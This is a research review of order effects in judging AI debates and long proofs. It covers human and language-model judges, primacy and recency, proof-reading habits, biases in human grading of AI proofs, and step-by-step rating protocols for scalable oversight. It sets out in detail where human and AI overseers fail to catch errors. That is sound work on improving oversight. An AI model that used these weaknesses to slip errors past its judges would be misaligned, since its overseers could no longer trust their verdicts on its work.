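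Judges with a false general belief corrected a wrong answer almost as often as other judges, but they were more likely to abandon a right one. Among judges who first chose the wrong specific claim, 33% of those with a false general belief switched, compared with 38% of those with a true one. Among judges who first chose the right claim, 28% of those with a false general belief switched (11 of 40), compared with 12% of the others (14 of 117).

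The debate may have pulled these judges back towards their general beliefs about the technology. But someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed and still picks the right claim about their history was probably guessing, and people give up guesses easily.

These results don't show how speaking order affects judges. Carro and colleagues avoided sequential turns because an earlier experiment had found that they can favour the second speaker. Using every debate in both orders stops a position effect from helping either side on average, but it doesn't measure the effect.

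### Confidence and changes of mind

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people have stronger views. They had 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each session took about 11 minutes and had three rounds, in which the judge could question the AI systems. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions.

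The two groups disagreed about COVID-19 in general, but before the debates they were about equally accurate on the specific claims, with mainstream judges right 64% of the time and sceptics 62%. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of entrenched false beliefs than the recruitment suggests. Rahman and colleagues also report that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and 5 for sceptics, but their test for a difference between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

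Their results on confidence bear more directly on early leanings.

| Confidence in the first answer (0 to 100) | Wrong answers corrected after a debate | Right answers lost after a debate | Right answers lost after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 62% | 12% | 41% |
| 40 to 70 | 50% | 20% | 36% |
| Above 70 | 33% | 13% | 27% |

Judges who were confident and wrong were about half as likely to change their minds after a debate as those who were unsure and wrong. A perfectly fair reader would show the same pattern, so this result alone doesn't show that confident people misread the arguments against them. Someone who gives the wrong answer a probability of 90% needs evidence with a Bayes factor of 9 to reach even odds, while someone at 60% needs only 1.5. An experimenter would need ratings of the individual arguments to show misreading.

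Carro and colleagues looked for a similar pattern and found only weak evidence of it. Judges with low initial confidence improved by about 4 points more than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Judges also often gave up their first answer after a single AI system argued against it. In the consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues, judges who began with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when an adviser argued for the wrong one. Those who began with the wrong answer switched in 75% of sessions when the adviser argued for the right one. If one-sided arguments sway people this easily, which side they hear first in a debate may be a greater risk than the opinions they bring to it. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues set out to measure the effect of hearing one side first.

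Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Debate limited this false confidence but did not prevent it. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after a consultancy and from 58 to 68 after a debate. Rahman and colleagues found that among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points in consultancies and by 10 in debates.

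Both studies asked everyone for an answer before the debate. The experiments on interim judgments suggest that committing to an answer can itself change how a person uses later evidence. A comparison group that answered only after reading the debate would show how much of the remaining stubbornness came from having already answered.

### When the judge already trusts the AI

In practice, a judge will often know which answer the AI system prefers and have good reason to think it's usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*. In their first experiment, 192 people considered questions that were hard for non-specialists and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and they gave probabilities for the two possible answers before and after a conversation with it.

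Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation began. This made them more accurate on questions that the model got wrong, but gave them no advantage overall. The two findings are compatible because the model's errors were a minority. In 100 such questions, the model is wrong on 25. If reading both sides raises people's accuracy on those by 12 points, they gain three answers, and a loss of only 4 points on the other 75 questions cancels the gain. (The 12 and 4 are made-up figures.)

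Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the purpose. Arguments for both sides aren't worth the trouble for someone who only wants the most correct answers. But people supervise an AI system largely to catch its mistakes, and a procedure that catches more of them may be worth using even if it also makes people doubt some correct answers.

In the second experiment, people read long answers from GPT-4 and checked them online, and half of them also got the model's advice on how to do the research. After checking, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. One explanation is confirmation bias, since people may search for support and stop when they find it. Web pages may also repeat the same mistake, or an answer may feel more familiar after half an hour of reading about it.

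Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people had done well with the help of a language model. On factual questions, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. The extra conversation may not have caused the errors, since people probably talk longer about questions they find hard. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the earlier success came from a simple rule, to answer the question yourself if you know the answer and otherwise accept the model's. But this rule fails when the judge doesn't know the answer and the model is wrong, and those are the questions for which researchers want scalable oversight.

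### Short debates and partial reading

All of these debates would fit on a few pages.

| Study | Length | When the judge gave an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Up to 600 words | Before and after |
| Liu and colleagues | About 610 to 830 words | After |
| Michael and colleagues | About 1,000 words on average | Before, and in every round |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds, about 11 minutes | Before and after |

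A fifty-page argument might have 20,000 words, about twenty times as many as the average session in the study by Michael and colleagues. Nobody has tested with people how that length affects the first-speaker advantage. The advantage might grow, because a reader needs a framework to keep track of so much material and will probably adopt the first one offered. It might also shrink, because the other side gets many more chances to point out what that framework leaves out.

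A more basic difference is that people may not read a long argument to the end. Even in short debates, judges in Michael and colleagues' study often chose to stop early. A judge who feels sure after ten pages and skims the other forty gives the early pages more weight, even without forgetting or misreading anything.

The experiments with fixed lengths were partly designed to prevent judges from rushing. Liu and colleagues didn't let people skip ahead, and Carro and colleagues excluded people who finished too quickly. These precautions make sense for short debates, but they remove the behaviour that might matter most in long ones.

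## How people read and check long proofs

Mathematicians check arguments that a single wrong step can invalidate, so their habits are a useful guide to how careful judges might read a long AI-written argument. Researchers have studied these habits through interviews, think-aloud sessions and eye tracking. Many mathematicians say in interviews that they skim a proof before checking it, but the eye-tracking studies have found little sign of this.

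Skimming matters because it could give readers an early leaning. Someone who skims ten pages, recognises a familiar strategy and thinks "this looks right" already has a verdict in mind when they start checking carefully.

### Whether experts skim first

Weber (2008) asked eight mathematicians to think aloud as they judged arguments in number theory. Seven first worked out an argument's structure, mainly by looking at what it assumed, and checked individual lines only if the structure was acceptable. Some also said they liked to read a proof through once for its general flow.

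An early fault could lead a reader to reject an argument without checking the rest. One faulty argument for the theorem "if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3" says in its second sentence that n equals 3m, which assumes the conclusion. One mathematician rightly rejected the argument as soon as he read that sentence.

Bias could more easily affect judgments of steps that looked plausible. The mathematicians judged 225 steps in total. They accepted 122 without comment, rejected 20 and couldn't decide on 6. They accepted the other 77 after some initial doubt, but worked out a full proof in only 15 of those cases. More often they relied on an informal reason (33 cases) or on examples alone (19). Twice, a mathematician accepted a general claim after testing a single case. A favourable leaning could easily tip a judgment like that, although Weber didn't measure leanings.

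Eye-tracking doesn't depend on what people remember or choose to report. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged six short proofs. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line after 50% of their reading time, which suggests they didn't skim the proof first. The students first looked at it after 66%. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than the students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines, as if the mathematicians were checking that each line followed from the one before.

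One of the six proofs has nine lines, and its fifth line falsely claims that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same (9 is a counterexample). All 12 mathematicians rejected this proof, compared with 10 of the 18 students. The four sound lines before the error didn't lead the mathematicians to accept it, but readers have very little time to build up trust in a proof this short.

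Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2013) objected that an average of 50% can hide many quick first readings. They reanalysed the same recordings and concluded that the mathematicians had often skimmed. By their count, half of the mathematicians finished an initial read-through of one proof within 30% of their total time. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* that this method treats any early glance at the last line as a skim. One reader's eyes landed there 0.6% of the way through, almost certainly by accident, and didn't return until 51%. According to Inglis and Alcock, the fastest initial read-through of that proof took roughly 30% of the reader's total time, so a time that short can't have been typical.

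Inglis and Alcock make the stronger case, but a reader can form an early leaning without skimming. A mathematician who reaches the end of a proof halfway through the session can spend the other half rereading earlier lines, probably with a provisional verdict in mind. A slow first reading might even produce a stronger leaning than a quick one, because the reader has found more reasons for it.

The 2012 proofs were all at undergraduate level, so Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, turned to research papers. Ten mathematicians each read a paper of 4 to 53 pages that they had already planned to read, taking 17 to 65 minutes. None of them skimmed, which the researchers defined as attention reaching the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time. Five read more or less straight through, and three read in order but went back over certain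 sections. One didn't understand the introduction and made little progress beyond the first few pages.

This seems to contradict a survey, *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014), in which 92% of mathematicians agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. But someone who skims one proof in five could agree with that, and there is about an 11% chance that none of ten such people would skim a given proof. The set-up may also have discouraged skimming, because readers had to move through the pages one at a time. Inglis and Alcock suggest that mathematicians might call the whole hour-long reading a skim.

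The ten mathematicians were reading to understand the paper, not to check it. This may be a minor limitation, since Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences between the two kinds of reading. The bigger limitation is that an eye tracker can't show what readers believe, and asking them for an opinion between readings might change what they believe.

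### Students who changed their verdicts

Repeated questioning seems to have helped the eight undergraduates interviewed by Selden and Selden (2003) in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*. The students, who had recently started a course on writing proofs, judged four arguments, only one of them valid, for a theorem about multiples of 3. The researchers recorded each student's verdicts at the beginning and end of each of two readings.

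| Stage | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Share of firm verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of first reading | 15 | 8 | 9 | 65% |
| End of first reading | 18 | 9 | 5 | 67% |
| Start of second reading | 23 | 7 | 2 | 77% |
| End of second reading | 26 | 6 | 0 | 81% |

Selden and Selden report that accuracy rose from 46% to 81% and describe the first figure as no better than chance. That description is harsh, because the 46% counts every "unsure" as a failure. If the students had settled those nine cases by tossing a coin, about 61% of the verdicts would have been right. Wrong verdicts fell only from 8 to 6, so most of the improvement came from students making up their minds. They had to, because the interviewer stopped accepting "unsure" at the end.

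The study had no control group that reread the arguments without being questioned, so something other than the questions may have caused the improvement. The students also had more time, and by the second reading they had seen all four arguments. The interviewer taught their course, and students may take a teacher's repeated questions about an argument as a hint that something is wrong with it. Because three of the four arguments were faulty, growing suspicion alone would have raised the scores. But suspicion can't explain all of the improvement, because the number of students who accepted the valid argument rose from five to eight.

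The questioning wasn't a systematic check of each line either. One student, KC, read an argument that proves the converse (if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is) and said she thought it was a proof. The interviewer asked her to explain a comparison she had made with another argument, then asked whether the result was good enough, and then whether she had finished. After 30 seconds of silence, she decided it wasn't a proof. The students were giving interim judgments on whole arguments. Unlike the people who judged Smith's murder case, they didn't keep to their first answers, but a teacher was encouraging them to think again.

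Another student, BH, had made a false start on her own proof of the theorem before finding one that worked. When she then read one of the faulty arguments, she misread a step as assuming the conclusion. Selden and Selden suspect that she was seeing her own earlier mistake. This is one anecdote, but it's a rare example of a reader's expectation changing what a line of a proof appears to say.

### What readers expect of the author

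The author's name can also create an expectation. In a series of web experiments, mathematicians and students rated how persuasive they found several arguments, on a scale from 0 to 100. An informal argument about the digits of π scored about 8 points higher when people knew that the prominent mathematician Timothy Gowers had written it. Among the 190 research mathematicians in the first experiment, a picture-based argument scored 17 points higher when it carried J. E. Littlewood's name. But names made no significant difference to the ratings of two formal proofs, one of them by the equally famous George Pólya.

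A plausible explanation is that a name influences readers only when the argument itself leaves them in doubt. These formal proofs were short enough for a mathematician to check. A fifty-page proof from an AI system would leave much more doubt, so the system's reputation might influence readers more, but the experiments included no proofs that long.

In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021), nine mathematicians judged arguments that supposedly came from either a colleague or an undergraduate. Most accepted an argument from a colleague but were more critical of the same argument from a student. This is partly because students are expected to show knowledge that colleagues can take for granted.

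Trust also affects how hard a reader looks for errors. Four of Weber's eight mathematicians said they were more inclined to think a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it. One of them would assume that the steps in a colleague's proof were probably correct and would work hard to justify each one. A good record is a legitimate reason to start with high odds that a proof is right, but it is a mistake to count that record again by reading each doubtful step more generously. Judges of an AI system whose proofs are usually right could easily make this mistake, and they would make it most in the rare proof that contains an error.

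Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, found in interviews that mathematicians also rely on one another's checks. If judges of an AI argument know each other's verdicts, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had judged independently.

### When experts disagree about validity

Experts don't always agree on which proofs are valid, which makes bias harder to measure. Selden and Selden called the one valid argument in their study "The Real Thing", but 5 of the 12 mathematicians in the 2012 eye-tracking study rejected it, as did 1 of the 8 in Weber's study. In the eye-tracking study, six mathematicians accepted a calculus proof and six rejected it. Some objected to how a proof was written, and others to how much it assumed.

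Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, found that 109 mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether to accept a single calculus proof. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, perhaps because being able to object to a particular line gives a reader more confidence than finding nothing wrong.

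Disagreement is much rarer for ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% a visual one, but agreement on the other three was above 98%. An experiment on order effects should therefore use clear errors, such as the claim to which 9 is a counterexample, so that differences in judges' standards aren't mistaken for differences in bias.

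### People grading AI-written proofs

People now grade many AI-written proofs, mostly to build benchmarks. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours on university-level problems. Two of them graded each problem whenever possible, and a third settled disagreements.

Graders agree more on whether a solution succeeds than on what is wrong with it. *IMProofBench* (2025) had several people regrade the answers to 43 research-level questions. In paired comparisons, they agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Two people answering a yes-or-no question at random would agree at least half the time, so 66.7% is low. The original graders knew their own questions better and might have agreed more.

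In *GTBench* (2026), experts graded AI answers in graduate-level graph theory. Their agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest on answers from models prompted to reason step by step. This may be because longer reasoning is harder to grade consistently, although a second pair of experts agreed almost as well on those answers as on the others (0.52 compared with 0.57).

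Some projects show graders an AI system's opinion as they work, which could give them an early leaning. After the first several hundred proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), the graders also saw a summary from the language model o4-mini. The researchers found no significant difference in how often human grades matched o4-mini's own verdicts before and after this change, and concluded that the summaries hadn't biased the graders.

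This test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a bias, because it didn't detect a benefit that the graders reported. They said the summaries helped them find errors more accurately. If so, their verdicts should have matched the model's more often when it was right, yet the overall match didn't detectably change. The test also compared earlier proofs with later ones, which may have differed in other ways. Giving summaries to a random half of the graders would be a better test.

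*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that two of its authors reviewed 29 AI-written proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong. They confirmed 26 of the errors and overturned the other three, so they weren't simply deferring to the judge. But they had its error report beside each proof, and it's easier to confirm a suspected error than to find one unaided. Their 90% agreement is therefore weak evidence of how many errors they would have found without the report.

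Human grades of proofs can be doubtful. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of AI judges disagreed with the human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. The researchers gave 40 of these to another model, GPT-5.5, without identifying which verdict was the human's, and it agreed with the human on 22 and the panel on 18. Allowing for how the researchers chose the 40, this suggests about 6% of all the human grades were open to dispute. Many of the disputes were about standards, such as whether a solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

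None of these projects tested whether the order of the material changed a verdict, or whether graders missed more errors late in a proof than early on. The QEDBench experts marked where they found errors, and those marks could be a starting point. But AI systems may make different kinds of errors at the beginning and end of a proof, so planting the same error in different places would be a better test.

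Long proofs also allow a direct test of order effects. Many rest on two lemmas (smaller results proved along the way) that don't depend on each other, so an experimenter can swap them without changing the content. If a good early impression makes readers less likely to notice errors, they should catch an error in one lemma less often when it follows a sound and elegant proof of the other. The experimenter would also need a version where the first proof is sound but dull, to separate the effect of a good impression from that of fatigue.

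### When a computer checks the steps

A formal proof avoids these problems for its steps, because a computer can check each one. In November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would take more than 20 years.

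*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. The checking program applies the same rules to every line, so neither fatigue nor an elegant opening affects how it checks later lines. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that computer checks also confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines. The same reader would still need about five weeks to read it.

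The computer confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people must still judge whether that statement means what they think it means. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, says that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of ½. A reader has to check that the formal version defines the function correctly and excludes only the negative even numbers. If a slip limited the statement to points with a real part greater than 1, where the function is never zero, the statement would be trivially true and the computer would accept a short proof of it.

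Selden and Selden's eight students struggled with a simple version of this problem, and at first only two correctly rejected the argument that proved the converse. Lean would reject that argument as a proof of the original theorem. But if someone had entered the converse into Lean by mistake, Lean would accept a correct proof of it, and a person would have to notice the mistake.

A reader who expects a particular theorem may still misread a slightly different formal statement as that theorem. But the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, so several people can check them independently and more than once.

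This remedy works only for claims that someone can state formally in a language like Lean. That excludes many questions that people might want AI systems to debate, such as who stole the necklace in Liu and colleagues' detective story.

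## Whether AI judges show the same order effects as people

Researchers often use language models in place of human judges because people are slow and expensive. Kenton and colleagues did so for these reasons in their study of debate and consultancy, which used about five million calls to language models, a scale that would not be feasible with people.

An AI judge can be useful without sharing people's biases. If order affects the judge equally under two protocols, it can still show which one leads to more correct verdicts. But if the protocols differ in who speaks last, or in when the judge has to answer, an AI judge whose order effects differ from people's could make the wrong protocol look better.

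### The same criminal cases for people and GPT models

Bessis and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 English translations of the six Polish criminal cases that Wojciechowski and colleagues had used with people. Each model gave 720 final ratings of guilt from 1 to 10, about as many as the human participants had given in total.

In the table, the recency effect is how much higher the final rating was when the incriminating part came last.

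| Judge | Recency effect, no interim rating | Recency effect, with interim rating | Change due to interim rating, incriminating part first | Change due to interim rating, exonerating part first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 | +0.70 | +1.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 | −0.04 | +0.33 |

GPT-4o's recency effect was at least as large as people's, and GPT-5.2's was much smaller. (The figure of 0.23 is imprecise. Each trial used a randomly chosen case, and GPT-5.2's ratings varied far more between cases than between orders.)

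The interim rating made people's final ratings more extreme in the direction of whichever part came last, but it made GPT-4o rate the defendant as more guilty in both orders. A researcher who had tested only GPT-4o might have concluded that interim questions make judges harsher, which would have been wrong about people.

Bessis and colleagues suggest that the model may anchor on its own earlier answer, which could explain the higher ratings when the incriminating part came first. But after reading only the exonerating part, the model presumably gave a low interim rating, which should have pulled its final rating down. Instead, the final rating rose by 1.27 points. The researchers propose asking the model something unrelated to guilt halfway through, which would show whether any extra question has this effect.

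Changing the instructions didn't help much. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its recency effect by 0.32 points, from about 1.5. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled its effect, adding 0.39 points. The models had to answer with only a number, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model writes out its reasoning first.

### Newer models and the timing of the question

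Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026), in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, tested whether it matters if a model updates its belief as it receives the evidence or only at the end. They found that many models had biases in the opposite direction from people's, and that newer models had stronger biases than their predecessors.

In the older human studies, people showed recency when they responded after each item and mostly primacy when they responded only at the end. A complete reversal in models would be primacy when they respond after each item and recency when they respond only at the end. Bessis and colleagues found recency in both GPT models when the models gave a single rating, which fits the second half of that reversal. But an interim rating increased recency, which doesn't fit the first half. The two studies may still be compatible, because the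 interim rating came after a whole block of evidence rather than after every item.

They also seem to disagree about newer models, although Bessis and colleagues compared only two. The kind of task may matter more than the age of the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer to each of the four positions in multiple-choice questions. When models answered directly, accuracy in the best and worst positions differed by 15.3 percentage points for a small Qwen3 model and by 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the small model to think step by step cut its gap to 5.1 points, and models that reasoned at length before answering were almost unaffected by the answer's position.

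This is good evidence that reasoning helps on questions with a clear right answer. Once a model has worked out the answer, where that answer appears on the list should matter little. But in a benchmark that @LechMazur (2026) posted, AI judges compared two stories and chose the one they saw first 63% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting was the most affected, choosing the first story 66% of the time. Judging a debate probably falls between these tasks, because there is a right answer but the judge can't simply work it out.

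The direction of the effect isn't consistent across models and tasks either. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence at different points among nine neutral items. In four of the models, the evidence changed the stated belief more when it came first. A judge who averages would be influenced less by early evidence, because the neutral items after it would dilute it. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) also found primacy in all ten conditions it tested on Gemma 4, but the effect was at least five times as large in some conditions as in others.

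Models can also show order effects where people show none. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people and models on scenarios about men and women in professions such as firefighting, varying whether the man or the woman came first. Leaving aside differences between professions, order accounted for 0.2% of the variation in people's answers, which was too small to distinguish from chance, compared with 12% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 27% in GPT-4o's. These percentages may exaggerate the contrast, because repeated answers from one model tend to vary less than answers from hundreds of people, so the same shift accounts for a larger share of the model's variation.

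### AI judges and the last speaker

Early AI judges tended to side with whoever spoke last in a debate. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge 1,300 written debates between people on a debating website. They chose the debates so that the last speaker had won exactly half of them by audience vote. GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker 63% to 67% of the time, depending on how the prompt labelled the two sides.

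Some of that excess may not be bias. In the full collection, the last speaker won the audience vote about 67.5% of the time. Suppose last speakers really made the better case in 70% of all debates and the audience picked the wrong winner 15% of the time. The audience would then have wrongly marked more last speakers as losers than as winners, and a perfect judge would side with the last speaker in about 61% of the balanced sample. (The 70% and 15% are made-up figures.)

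Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that speaking second was an advantage in debates between AI systems. Four models debated 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with three turns each of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate. In five of the six model pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 sequential debates.

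Having the last word may explain some of this advantage. But the first speaker also chose which side to defend, and the experimenters misled it about the judge. They described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's own, and models often switched to the side this imaginary judge would like, leaving the second speaker with the other side. The real judge had no such views, and its verdicts on a given question usually favoured the same side whoever was debating, so the first speaker could have switched to a side that was likely to lose.

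The choice of side alone could therefore produce a large second-speaker advantage. Suppose that in 80% of debates the judge favours the side the models believe, regardless of speaking order, and that the first speaker argues against that side in 70% of all debates. The second speaker then wins 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Assigning sides at random would have ruled this out.

Carro and colleagues nevertheless gave this result as a reason for avoiding sequential turns in their 2026 experiments with people, although no person had judged a debate in the earlier study. Simultaneous turns are still a sensible choice, but the result is poor evidence about which speaker people favour. When Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested detective debates on people, the first speaker did better.

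Accuracy results can't settle whether AI judges show the same order effects as people. Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders of the answers had little effect on AI judges' accuracy. But a judge that is right 80% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 60% when it comes second averages 70%, the same as an unbiased judge that is right 70% of the time in either order. They also found no significant difference between turn styles, but that result has the same limitation if the honest debater spoke second about half the time.

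### Is primacy unavoidable?

*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) argues that primacy is mathematically unavoidable in language models. Most of these models use a causal mask, which, as MIT News explains, lets each word draw only on the words before it. The first word can therefore influence how the model processes every later word.

Wu and colleagues measure this advantage by adding up the attention each word receives. Suppose each of four words divides one unit of attention equally among itself and the words before it. The first word receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1 units, and the last receives only 1/4.

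Their theorem is much weaker than its name, "Primacy Bias Inevitability", suggests. It states only that, for at least one text, some reordering changes the model's output, however slightly. A recency effect would satisfy it too. The proof also assumes that the output depends on position, which is close to what it is meant to prove.

A causal mask also does not always give earlier words more attention. Suppose the first two of three words attend only to themselves, while the third divides its attention equally between itself and the second. The second word then receives 1.5 units of attention in total, and the first receives 1. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports a strong preference for recent words in real models. The preference grew from layer to layer, until the final layer relied almost entirely on the word immediately before the prediction.

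A weaker version of the argument, that one-way processing may encourage primacy, is more convincing. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained models to recall lists. A model that processed the list in one direction showed strong primacy, but T5, which can read in both directions, didn't. The paper also linked recency to the demands of the training data, so training can encourage recency instead, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 showed recency in the criminal cases.

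Wu and colleagues also ran two experiments on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. In one, 289 people estimated quantities such as the length of the Nile. The irrelevant number affected their estimates more when they saw it before the background information than after it. In the other, with 175 people, this difference was larger when participants had to remember a six-digit number instead of a two-digit one.

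These experiments suggest that early information has more influence when memory is under strain, which is relevant to anyone judging a long argument without notes. They don't confirm the theory about language models. The predicted size of the human effect, 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations, depends on a scaling constant that the researchers took from earlier human studies. The language-model part of the calculation contributes a factor of only about 0.05, so the constant must be roughly 7 to 11. The observed effect doesn't clearly match the prediction either, because Wu and colleagues report 0.52 but their averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79.

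An irrelevant number is also very different from an argument. Mock jurors who read relevant evidence on both sides often showed recency, so reading in sequence does not always produce primacy.

### Correcting for order, and longer arguments

Wu and colleagues point out that averaging an AI judge's verdicts over every possible order quickly becomes impractical, since ten items have more than 3.6 million orders. But a random sample of 100 orders reduces the typical error to 5 percentage points or less. A debate with three rounds of simultaneous turns has eight versions if the experimenter only swaps the two speeches within each round.

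An AI judge can read each of the eight versions without remembering the others. A person would remember earlier versions, so an experimenter has to give different versions to different people. This balances the order across the group, but each person's verdict may still depend on the version they read. Averaging an AI judge's verdicts over all the orders can therefore make its judgments more consistent, but it doesn't show how reliable a single person's verdict would be.

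An AI judge that shows the same order effects as people in short debates could still differ from them on a fifty-page proof. Wu and colleagues predict that primacy grows with the logarithm of a text's length, which would make it about 45% stronger in a 20,000-word argument than in a 900-word debate. However, *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's biases change as the input approaches the maximum it can process. People have no fixed limit of this kind, but they get tired, skim and take breaks.

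## Protocols that collect step judgments before a verdict

Asking judges who is winning can change whom they end up favouring. An alternative is to have judges rate whether each step holds, and ask for a verdict only after they have rated every step. People have rated hundreds of thousands of steps in AI-written solutions, mainly to train and test AI graders. Some procedures in hiring, exam marking and forensic science also delay the overall judgment.

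### Rating a solution step by step

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people check AI-written solutions to grade-school math problems. Each person saw the problem, a reference solution and the AI's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. The researchers then labelled every earlier step correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. The 9,856 step labels in their training set therefore come from only 1,560 human decisions about where a solution first went wrong.

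*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) came closer to collecting a judgment on every step. People labelled steps positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels. They knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem. In the main phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels, they stopped labelling a solution at the first negative step.

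Knowing the answer can create an early leaning. Only 13% of the solutions in that main phase reached the correct answer, so an experienced labeller had good reason to expect a mistake before reading step 1. A correct answer can create the opposite leaning and lead a labeller to miss errors. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the earliest error in solutions to four sets of problems. In the hardest set, 52% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a faulty step.

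People also agree less about the reasoning when the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues' training data concentrated on problems the AI system tended to get wrong, and two annotators chose the same first mistake 92% of the time. For solutions with correct answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound. But most of these solutions were sound, so annotators would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.34.

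The annotators for ProcessBench had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators out of at most five gave the same result, and they discarded about 30% of the solutions. This makes the benchmark cleaner but leaves out the cases on which careful people disagree. A judge of an AI argument on an open question has no reference solution and can't discard the hard cases.

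In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts rate every step of a solution instead of stopping at the first error. Rating 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step, including three rounds of review. A solution counted as wrong if any of its steps was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got only 4 of its 72 solutions right under this rule, although more than half of its steps were correct.

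Researchers also have to decide what counts as a wrong step. Pandit and colleagues rejected any step that built on an earlier mistake, so a rater who wrongly rejects step 3 will also reject every step that depends on it. Asking whether a step follows if the earlier statements are true would keep the ratings separate. Conventions also differ on gaps in the reasoning. The AI checker in *LeanPRM* (2026) was trained on labels that mark the first unjustified step, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. As training continued, the number of solutions in which the checker flagged a step too early by ProcessBench's standard rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379. The checker's developers suspect that the difference in conventions explains most of its shortfall on ProcessBench, but they haven't tested this.

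Some raters also see an AI system's opinion, as in *The Open Proof Corpus*. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), people checked an AI judge's rating of each step and could see its reasons. The annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) saw AI assessments and predictions of the first wrong step, and were told not to trust them by default.

| Source | What raters saw besides the solution | Did they stop at the first error? |
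|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Reference solution | Yes |
| Lightman and colleagues | Correct final answer | Yes, in the main phase |
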